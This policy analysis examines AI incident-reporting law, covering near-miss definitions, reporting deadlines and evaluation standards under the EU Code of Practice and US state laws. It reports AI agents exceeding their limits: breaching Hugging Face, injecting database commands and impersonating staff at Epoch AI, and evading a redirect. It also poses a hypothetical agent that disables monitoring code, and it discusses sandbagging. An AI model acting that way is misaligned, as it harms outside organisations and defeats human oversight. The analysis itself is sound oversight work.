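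Some critics want to keep the law narrow on principle. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. Near misses fit that principle to a degree, because they are events that actually happened, even though the harm did not occur.

### Who proposes what

GovAI's brief of 18 September 2026 goes furthest. It recommends that lawmakers:

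- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
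- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The recommendation on fixing failures addresses the problem that the Washington collision exposed. Without it, the other recommendations could produce a large collection of records without leading to any changes.

OpenAI made a narrower proposal on 21 August. It asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI used the term for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security. OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin,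 2026).

The word "could" would cover some near misses, but both conditions must apply. The Hugging Face breach would qualify. The wiki edits mostly would not, since anyone may edit the wiki. The visa applications would not qualify, nor would an attack by an agent on only OpenAI's own servers. The published wording calls for monitoring but does not clearly require a report. Fortune (2026) notes that such safeguards can be expensive, so a legal requirement would probably be a greater burden on OpenAI's smaller rivals.

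The Frontier Model Forum prefers to keep most near misses out of mandatory reporting. It distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, from information sharing, an ongoing and usually voluntary exchange. It considers sharing better for near misses and other early warnings, and fears that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report.

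The distinction is useful, but the Forum's arrangement does not yet fill the gap. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". An agent's escape might fit one of these categories, but near misses have no category of their own. Members have so far shared information only with each other, and the Forum is still exploring how to include governments. It reports "concrete safety and security improvements" without describing them.

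California's emergency office has not proposed a change. It told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at AI companies, but few people are asking for that. A near-miss rule could exclude a stolen staff laptop and still cover a model that breaks into another company. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing the law, says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

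### A draft definition and two hard cases

A workable definition has to exclude trivial misbehaviour without asking developers to estimate tiny probabilities. One way is to count the safeguards that were left:

> A reportable near miss is an event during the training, testing, internal use or deployment of a frontier model in which (a) the model acted outside its authorised limits, or a person gained unauthorised access to the model or dangerous help from it; (b) the event could plausibly have led to death, serious injury, or major damage to property or essential services; and (c) only luck, the restraint of the model or person involved, or a single remaining safeguard prevented that harm. Behaviour that stays within a test designed to provoke it does not count.

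The theft of a leading model's weights would qualify, because only the thieves' restraint would then protect the public. The visa applications would not, because they could not plausibly have led to serious harm. The Hugging Face breach probably would, because the agents had keys to several internal systems and little except their narrow goal kept them from doing major damage.

An event from October 2026 is harder to classify. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, tried to inject commands into its database, and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory Labs redirected them to a copy of the site, they got back to the real one. Nobody was harmed, and both organisations voluntarily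 published accounts.

The agents clearly exceeded their limits, but the event is not reportable under the draft's wording, because a research group's website is not an essential service and the worst plausible outcome was probably some lost or stolen data. Yet the same agents might have done the same to a hospital's website, and the cause closely resembles that of the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI had also set impossible tasks. Lawmakers could extend the definition to cover any target the agents might have chosen, but this would bring in a great many minor events. It is also unclear who should report, because the evaluator saw everything and the models' developers may have seen nothing.

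The other case is imaginary and takes place entirely inside a developer. An agent writing training code for the next model adds a line that would stop the company's monitoring software from recording some of that model's actions. An engineer notices the line the same afternoon and deletes it before training starts. The logs do not show whether the agent made a mistake or meant to hide something.

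The developer could argue that this was an ordinary bug, that the agent had permission to edit the code, and that many safeguards remained because several rounds of testing would have followed before release. But if those tests relied on the same monitoring software, the line would have weakened all of them, and the engineer may have been the only safeguard that still worked. The answer depends on how independent the company's safeguards are, which an outside authority could not judge from a short report.

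## Where to set the reporting threshold and the deadline

An engineer who finds a suspicious line in her company's training code needs to know whether the law covers it, how sure the company must be that a model caused harm before it has to report, and how soon the report is due. Even a law with a broad definition of a serious incident can produce late reports if it sets the threshold or the deadline badly.

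### Four choices inside a threshold

Lawmakers who set a reporting threshold make four choices:

- how severe the harm or danger must be;
- how strong the causal link between the model and the harm must be;
- what the developer must know before the clock starts;
- how much time it then has.

A law can be strict about the deadline and lenient about severity. New York will give developers a fifth of the time that California does, counted from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. But both states require the same severity, so developers won't have to report a stolen model to either state if it has hurt nobody. The EU's Code of Practice requires less evidence of causation, since a reasonable likelihood of a link between the model and the harm is enough.

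The choices also affect each other. Even with a 24-hour deadline, a report may arrive months after the event if the clock starts only when the developer is certain. A very short deadline works only if developers may report a suspicion and correct it later. An authority can ask developers to report fairly minor events if each report is short and not urgent.

Lawmakers deciding how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported can learn from older industries. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim review reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. A reporting system can invite reports of any possible problem or list particular types of incident. It can also set the threshold by the outcome, by how the system behaved or by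 whether someone broke a procedure. Wei and Heim leave open which approach suits AI.

An outcome such as an injury is easy to recognise but comes late. Behaviour gives an earlier warning but is harder to define, as the states' item on deception shows. For events inside a developer, a breach of procedure may be the most useful trigger. If a company's rules require a test to run offline, nobody has to argue about severity when an agent reaches the internet. But the company writes those rules, so one with few rules would have little to report.

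*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, by Alejandro Ortega, develops a similar idea for threats to national security. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. One claim might be that the model cannot help an unskilled attacker break into a company network. Any event that weakens a claim would be an incident, so if an unskilled attacker did break in with the model's help, the developer would have to report it even if the attacker did no damage.

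This threshold adapts to each model and can catch a warning sign before anyone is hurt. But many surprising outputs slightly weaken some claim in the safety case, so the rule would need to specify how much a claim must be weakened before a report is required. A developer could also report less by making fewer or vaguer claims, unless a regulator reviewed safety cases and sent weak ones back.

Vague thresholds make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. When the US road safety regulator did not specify which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed or that the problems affected safety. Wei and Heim note that one manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

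Exemptions can have the same effect. Some US states did not require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. SB 53's exception for tests designed to elicit deception could become a similar loophole if a developer described most of its tests that way. A regulator could guard against this by asking developers to record the purpose of each test before running it.

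### The deadlines compared

| Rule | Event | First report due | The clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| | Death | 10 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
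| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| AI Act, Article 55 alone | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | discovers that risk |
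| New York and Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred |
| Ortega's proposal | Event that weakens a claim in the national security case | 24 hours | discovers the incident |

The Code gives a developer two days to report a disrupted power grid but ten days to report a death. This is probably because officials can still act on a disruption, which may be spreading, whereas a report can no longer help the person who died. This reasoning fails when one death is the first of many. If a popular model is giving a lethal answer to a common medical question, more people could die before the report is due.

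California's 24-hour rule follows the same logic more directly, since it depends on whether the danger is still present. The urgent notice goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police. Ortega also justifies his 24-hour limit by saying it would let the government coordinate an emergency response to contain the threat. If no official is ready to act within a day, such a deadline mostly produces reports with little detail.

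A fast first report will often be incomplete or wrong. Wei and Heim therefore suggest a phased duty for severe AI incidents, in which a developer gives notice soon after discovery and adds details and findings later. The Code already requires a signatory to follow its first report with updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report but does not require it to.

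OpenAI's month-long delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach is a good argument for phased reporting. According to Fischer and Presta, the company wanted to finish its own investigation first, but later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Under a phased rule, a company can't withhold its first report until its investigation is finished.

### When the clock starts

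"Discovering", "becoming aware" and "determining" can refer to quite different moments. In an invented example, a developer is using a model that is already on the market to run agents inside the company, and all the laws in the table are in force.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | An agent breaks into an ambulance service's dispatch system and stops it for an hour. An ambulance arrives late, and the patient suffers lasting heart damage |
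| 2 | The developer's monitoring software raises an alert, but nobody reads it |
| 5 | An engineer reads the alert and sees that an agent contacted an outside server |
| 9 | The engineer's team learns that the server ran the dispatch system and that the agent shut it down |
| 14 | The ambulance service tells the developer about the patient |
| 21 | The developer's investigation confirms that the shutdown delayed the ambulance |

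Under the Code, the five-day period for reporting a cybersecurity breach starts on day 9, so the first report is due on day 14. On day 5 the engineer knew only that an agent had contacted a server, though an official could argue that the period started then. The patient's injury is a second ground for reporting, with a deadline of day 29. The two-day deadline for infrastructure doesn't apply, because the service recovered within an hour.

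New York's reporting period starts on day 14, when the developer knows about both the attack and the injury and can reasonably believe that the attack led to the injury. The report is due on day 17.

In California, the deadline depends on what "discovering" means, which SB 53 does not define. The developer could say that it discovered a critical safety incident only on day 21, when it confirmed the cause, making the report due on day 36. The Attorney General could reply that the developer discovered it on day 14, making the report due on day 29. If the agent still had access to the dispatch system on day 14, the 24-hour rule would probably apply, and the developer would have to warn an authority by day 15.

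So for the same event, the first report could be due on day 14 in the EU and day 36 in California. Much of that gap comes from when the clock starts. A 15-day deadline that started on day 9 would end on day 24, the same day as a three-day deadline that started on day 21. Shortening the deadline may therefore achieve very little if the law is vague about when it starts.

EU data protection law has already faced this problem, because it gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data. They also allow a short investigation before the 72 hours begin. The AI Office could read the Code in a similar way, which would fit the Code's own wording on reasonable likelihood.

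None of the deadlines runs from day 2, when the monitoring software raised an alert that nobody read. This is awkward because a developer that ignores its alerts gets more time to report than one that reads them. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police shows how much the date of detection can matter. According to Hoefer, the model submitted the tip in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Anthropic was fairly quick measured from detection, but the police measured from July and criticised a delay of roughly two months.

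One remedy is to count the deadline from when the developer should have known of the incident. The US rule on breaches of health records does this by treating a breach as discovered on the first day that an organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. For AI, this would lead to arguments about what diligence requires, since a single test can produce tens of thousands of messages. A developer might even turn off sensitive alerts so that nobody could say it should have acted on them. The rule would therefore work better alongside a separate duty to monitor.

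An easier step is to require three dates in each report: when the event happened, when the developer detected it, and when the developer understood it. An authority could then see which developers are slow to detect incidents and which are slow to report them.

### How the threshold changes the number of reports

A lower threshold brings in more useful reports and many more useless ones. In an invented example, developers record 1,000 anomalous events a year, and 20 of these reveal a serious weakness, such as a flaw that lets agents escape from test environments. If the rule covers only actual harm, developers file 2 reports, one of which reveals a serious weakness. If it also covers near misses, they file 200 reports, which reveal 18 of the 20 weaknesses.

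Half of the reports under the harm-only rule reveal a serious weakness, compared with 9% under the broad rule. But the harm-only rule misses 19 weaknesses, while the broad rule misses 2.

If an official needs three working days to study a report, the harm-only rule takes 6 days a year and the broad rule takes 600. At 200 working days per person, the broad rule needs three full-time analysts. They would find 17 more weaknesses in the extra 594 days, or one for about every 35 days of work. That is well worth the time if one of those weaknesses could let agents into a hospital's network.

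The broad rule looks much worse if the authority has only one analyst. That person can study a third of the reports and will find about 6 of the 18 weaknesses, unless something in the reports shows which ones to read first.

Under a two-tier rule, developers sort events by severity before reporting them. Suppose 10 of the 200 events are grave enough for a fast individual report, and developers describe the other 190 in a few lines each in quarterly summaries. The official spends three days on each fast report, an hour on each summary entry, and three more days on each of the 30 entries that look most worrying. With eight-hour days, the total is about 30 + 24 + 90 = 144 days, which one analyst can manage.

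| Rule | Reports to the authority | Staff days needed | Weaknesses found with enough staff | Weaknesses found by one analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 2 | 6 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Broad, single tier | 200 | 600 | 18 of 20 | About 6 of 20 |
| Two tiers | 10 fast reports and 190 summary entries | 144 | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The figure of 15 assumes that 4 of the weaknesses appear in the fast reports and that the official spots 11 of the other 14 in the summaries. If developers wrote the summaries so blandly that the official spotted only 3, the official would find 7 weaknesses in total, and the two-tier rule would lose nearly all its advantage. The two-tier rule is also slower, because up to three months can pass before anyone outside the company hears of an event reported in a quarterly summary.

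The share of AI incidents that cause harm is unknown, but healthcare data suggests that a rule requiring reports only when harm occurs could miss many incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused no harm.

### What should go in each tier

The fast tier should contain events that an authority may need to act on at once, or that could quickly get worse. Death, serious injury and disruption of essential services qualify. So does the theft of a frontier model's weights, because officials might still be able to stop the thieves from using or selling them. An agent's intrusion into an outside organisation also belongs here, since the victim may not know who attacked it or whether the attack is over. Other near misses can go in the summaries.

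New York's 72-hour deadline and reasonable-belief threshold seem about right for the fast tier. Together they give a company time to check that an alert is real but not to finish an investigation. The first report could be a single page listing the dates, the systems affected, the steps taken so far and a person to call.

Under this rule, OpenAI would have had three days from finding the evidence, until 23 July, to report the Hugging Face breach. It announced the breach publicly on 21 July, so the deadline would not have been hard to meet. The visa applications would have gone in a quarterly summary. The German wiki edits are a harder case, because OpenAI disputes that its agents tried to hack the site. A developer could reasonably report the edits in a summary if it had also told the site's moderator.

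A good rule would require the developer to tell an affected organisation directly, whichever tier the event falls into, because a report to a regulator does not by itself warn the victim. In the Philadelphia case, the police needed to know the tip was false far more urgently than any AI regulator did.

A developer will be tempted to put an embarrassing event in a summary instead of a fast report. The rules could reduce this problem by letting the authority demand a full report on any summary entry, and by letting a developer that is unsure file a fast report and withdraw it later without penalty.

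The tiers also serve different purposes. Wei and Heim distinguish between learning from incidents and holding companies responsible for them, and find that few reporting systems do both, because companies share less when a report may lead to a fine. In most of the industries they studied, regulators receive the mandatory reports, while bodies without the power to punish tend to run the systems meant for learning. For AI, the fast reports could go to the regulator and the summaries to a technical institute. Companies might then write franker summaries, but the institute would need to be able to pass on warnings of urgent danger.

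There is some evidence that mandatory reporting changes behaviour. After US states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

Voluntary reporting systems have a mixed record. Aviation's confidential system works well, but when US regulators copied it for railways, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers may be more like railways than airlines, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Quarterly summaries should therefore be mandatory, even if the penalties for mistakes in them are light.

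A mandatory system for developers would still miss incidents that only other people see. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. It found that each kind is too limited on its own. Voluntary reporting in healthcare left out incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, and the public databases of AI incidents depend on volunteers and media coverage.

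Recent events support them, since outside researchers found the edits to the German wiki. But a channel for the public has to be easy to find. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with a product, 81% told the retailer or service provider and only 10% told a government agency. A patient who gets a dangerous answer from a pharmacy's chatbot will probably complain to the pharmacy, so the law could require such businesses to pass serious complaints on to the model's developer.

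Dixon and Frase also want common minimum requirements across agencies, so that reports are comparable. This would also help developers like the one in the ambulance case, which might have to report to authorities in the EU and three US states in the same month. A single report could replace the American ones if the US followed the model of the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which accepts one report of an oil spill or a railway accident and passes it to the agencies concerned.

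### Government proposals in autumn 2026

The breaches of 2026 led several governments to propose their own reporting rules. The proposals focus on which events to cover and who should receive reports, and mostly don't specify when the time limit for reporting starts.

In October, the White House's task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that developers "immediately disclose" any incident involving their models and promptly repair the damage, according to Hoefer. It adopted its charter at its first formal meeting that month, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. At the same meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan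 (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

This sounds stricter than any of the state laws, but "immediately" could be counted from the event, the first alert or the end of an investigation. The demand also has little legal force, because no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out.

The administration has since emphasized incentives more. On 12 November, the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). These reports would come from victims, who may notice an attack well before the developer does.

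A White House memo dated 7 December then gave federal agencies 12 months to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats, including incidents they have no duty to disclose. Agencies should also propose ways to reduce the legal risk of reporting, though companies would remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). The memo concerns voluntary reports and sets no deadline for developers. Michael's process still appears to be in development.

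On 28 October, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot in which interested countries would agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely. Wong wants to include near misses, which he pointed out may not trigger existing reporting requirements. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he made the proposal at an online meeting involving the European Commission and 22 countries.

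The pilot is still a proposal. It would not replace national deadlines, and countries can exchange only what their developers and other organisations tell them. Its main value would be common categories, which would make it easier to compare reports across countries and spot a weakness that several developers share.

Australia has gone further towards a mandatory duty. In September, the government consulted on national standards that could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents, according to *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed the Medicare breach. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticises the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure, and recommends that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound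 AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents.

Including misaligned behaviour could make Australia's threshold much lower than those of the EU and the US states. The German wiki edits and the visa applications would probably both count, although neither did serious harm. Australia would therefore have a particularly strong reason to separate urgent reports from periodic ones.

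The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but this did not create a duty to report or set a start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). On 10 November, it also announced plans for a new regulator and for security obligations that would require frontier developers to report incidents to officials (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The government has not set a date for introducing the legislation.

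New York already has a statute, and its duty to report within 72 hours begins on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules under the statute. The office can't lower the level of harm that the legislature chose, but it could explain when a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief. For instance, a rule could start the 72 hours once a developer knows that someone has been injured and that its own logs show one of its agents in the system that failed. In the ambulance case, the 72 hours would then start on day 14, and the developer couldn't wait for its investigation to end before reporting.

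## What the rules require of a safety evaluation

Developers evaluate a model to learn what could go wrong before an incident happens, and lawmakers have to decide how much testing is enough. The EU sets a standard that every provider's testing must meet. California and New York mostly require a large developer to publish its own testing method and follow it.

### A standard in the EU, a published method in the states

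Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires standardised, state-of-the-art testing, so the AI Office can find that a provider's tests were too weak even if the provider ran them carefully and described them honestly. But no standards for the quality of such evaluations existed when the EU began to require them, as Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*.

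SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, according to the text in AGORA. These include capability thresholds, mitigations, how the company uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations, and how it reviews its own assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which external evaluators took part. None of these provisions sets a minimum for the tests.

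New York requires slightly more. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the state's rulemaking authority broad, so the new office could probably define how much detail is enough. A rule prescribing particular tests would be harder to justify, because the statute requires only a description. Illinois also requires yearly audits, but these too check companies against "their own standards", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

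Suppose a developer's framework calls for a hacking test of 100 multiple-choice questions and treats any score below 80% as safe. The model scores 70%, and the company publishes the result and releases the model. In California, the company has followed its framework. In the EU, the AI Office could reject the test because a quiz does not show whether a model can break into a network. California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the company could violate this ban by claiming that the quiz proved the model harmless. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

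Suppose a company promises 30 days of expert testing in its framework but stops after 10 because the experts have found nothing. California's Attorney General could seek a penalty without having to show that 10 days were too few. A careful lawyer will therefore advise the company to promise less. Signatories to the Code of Practice must both carry out their own frameworks and meet the Code's requirements for testing.

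### From a scenario to an estimate

Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies the model's systemic risks (Commitment 2 of the Code) and analyses each one (Commitment 3). It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights.

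The table follows one risk, help with a cyberattack, through the process. The Code sets the steps, but the hospital case and its numbers are invented.

| Step | What the Code requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk (Measure 2.1) | Assess the four listed risks and any others found | Cyber offence is on the list, so the developer cannot leave it out |
| Write scenarios (2.2) | Describe ways in which the risk could materialise | A moderately skilled gang uses the model to enter a hospital group's network and lock its patient records for ransom |
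| Gather outside information (3.1) | Use sources such as incident databases, market analyses and expert interviews | Past cases suggest that such gangs often get into one computer but fail to reach the rest of the network |
| Evaluate the model (3.2) | Run state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones | People with the gang's level of skill attack a replica of the network, with and without the model |
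| Model the risk (3.3) | Set out the path from the model to the harm | Combine the number of gangs, their chance of success and the damage per attack |
| Estimate the risk (3.4) | Give the probability and severity of harm | Four more successful attacks a year, costing €120 million |
| Monitor after release (3.5) | Gather evidence on what the model does and how people use it | Watch hacking forums and known malware for signs of the model's use |

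In the test, 80 people try to reach the patient records. Half have the model with its safeguards switched off, and half have only ordinary tools and internet search. Researchers call this a human uplift study because it measures how much more people can do with the model than without it. Twelve of 40 people with the model succeed, compared with four of 40 without it, so the model raises the success rate from 10% to 30%.

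If 20 such gangs attack European hospitals each year, all of them use the model, and each success costs €30 million, the extra damage is 20 × (0.30 − 0.10) × €30 million = €120 million a year. If the released model's safeguards deny useful help to three-quarters of the gangs, five still get help, and the extra damage falls to 5 × 0.20 × €30 million = €30 million a year. The signatory's report on the model must give the AI Office this comparison between the risk from the fully elicited model and the risk with mitigations. Whether €30 million a year is acceptable is a separate decision.

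The estimates depend as much on the assumed number of gangs as on the test result. If there were 60 gangs instead of the assumed 20, every estimate would triple, and no test of the model could reveal the error. The Code also lets a signatory express its estimate in words, so it could report the risk to the AI Office as "moderate" without giving a number.

Samwald and colleagues require the report to explain how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation and elicited the model's capabilities. The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show whether a task was realistic, but they can miss an intermittent fault. If a fault affected one run in ten, there would be about a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none of the five samples showed it.

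The public may see none of this, because signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises this condition for limiting public scrutiny. California is stricter and requires large developers to publish their summaries for every new frontier model, though they may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

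After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to its most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the Code's rules for such testing, and it usually cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. If these researchers found that half of the gangs could get around the safeguards, the €30 million estimate would double.

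### What Appendix 3 demands of the tests

Appendix 3 sets quality standards for the evaluations in a full assessment. The first is "high scientific and technical rigour", which the Code divides into three parts.

Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. A developer can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs and checks that the test's answers were not in the training data. The hospital study is weak on internal validity because it had only 40 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in success runs from about 3 to 37 percentage points, so the €120 million estimate could be anything from €18 million to €222 million, even if every other assumption is right.

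External validity means the results are a usable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. The developer would have to document how its replica differs from a real hospital, which might have security staff watching the network. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. The developer could demonstrate reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office its test code or by having an outside team repeat the work.

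A signatory must also elicit the model's abilities with techniques that are at least state of the art, to avoid missing any and to stop the model from deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. The elicitation must at least match what realistic misusers could do, and the model must be tested with the tools it is likely to have in use. The European Commission cites the requirement about tools as one reason providers must consider how their models work as agents.

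A gang can also try again when an attack fails. If a model succeeds in 20% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A test that allows only one attempt would make the model look much less useful to the gang than it is. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares practice at eight developers, reports that some weapons-related tests measured success rates over five attempts and that hacking tests had flexible limits on how long a model could work.

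The Code lets developers decide how to describe misusers in the scenarios they write at the start. A developer that imagines only amateurs gives itself an easier test. The Code is much more specific about outsiders who might steal a model, describing them as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A developer is free to use the same description for its hacking scenarios, and the AI Office could reasonably ask why it had not.

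Signatories must also test their mitigations, including against deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The more a release decision depends on a mitigation, the more thoroughly they must test it. In the hospital case, the safeguards cut the estimated extra damage by €90 million a year, so a few dozen refused requests would be weak evidence that they work. The developer must also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective later.

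The evaluation team needs technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD, three years of work in the field, or having developed a widely used evaluation method. The team must also have enough time, computing power, staff and engineering help. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, the team also gets access to the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and a version with few or no safeguards.

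The words "as appropriate" are vague. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. It reports that external evaluators often receive limited access and information, and little time.

Finally, both the signatory's own staff and external evaluators must test the model. The external evaluators need expertise in the risk, sound information security and, if they see confidential material, an agreement to protect it. A signatory does not need external evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and still could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

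The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. With another 20 business days for the tests, the process takes eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations. A developer that starts looking a month before release would therefore struggle to show that it searched early.

### Lighter tests and similarly safe models

A full assessment takes too long to repeat every time a model changes, so the Code also provides for lighter tests that need not meet Appendix 3. Signatories run these at "trigger points", which they choose and justify in their frameworks. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development, or a decision to give the model new tools or more users. For instance, a developer could run an automated set of hacking tasks each time training computation doubles. If the score jumped from 15% to 45%, the developer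 should test more thoroughly or start a full assessment.

At a minimum, the Code requires a signatory to carry out a full assessment before placing a model on the market. It requires another if something seriously undermines the case for release, such as a new ability or a serious incident, and normally every six months for a company's most capable models. A model that stays inside the company may therefore get only lighter tests unless their results call for more. This matters because an unreleased prototype led the attack on Hugging Face. The state laws, as written, go further on this point because they require a large developer's framework to cover the review of risk assessments before extensive internal use.

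A signatory can also do less for a model that resembles a safe one. It must first have a reference model whose risks it has no reasonable grounds to think unacceptable and whose design and behaviour it knows well. The reference model must have been through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The new model then qualifies if it meets three conditions:

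- the developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to materialise;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error;
- no known difference between the models, and nothing else, suggests a material increase in risk.

The comparison applies to one risk at a time. Suppose a developer makes a smaller version of a fully assessed model and gives it extra training in chemistry. The small model scores 41% on hacking tasks, compared with 43% for the original, but does much better on questions about toxic compounds. It could count as similarly safe for cyber offence but not for chemical weapons. The developer would then need external evaluators only for chemical weapons, but would still have to run its own evaluations of both risks.

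The rule saves effort where more outside testing would probably reveal little. But minor gains in ability do not count under it if they do not materially increase risk, and these gains could accumulate. If each of six successive models scored one point higher than the last and served as the reference for the next, the sixth would score five points above the first, though no single step would look important. The AI Office could prevent this by insisting on comparison with the last model that external evaluators tested. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

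### What counts as state of the art

The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time. A company therefore cannot defend a weak test just by showing that its competitors use it too. This matters because industry practice was poor when the Code appeared. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

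A signatory may use a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. For example, a simple programming test would be enough to dismiss the hospital scenario if the model could not write a working program at all, but few frontier models will be cleared by such a simple test.

The developer first decides what counts as state of the art. It must record why it chose a method and give that record to the AI Office on request. The Office can disagree, and the EU's courts would make the final decision, though they do not appear to have ruled on the phrase yet. The Office will probably settle most disputes in informal talks with companies, so outsiders may not learn what standard it applies.

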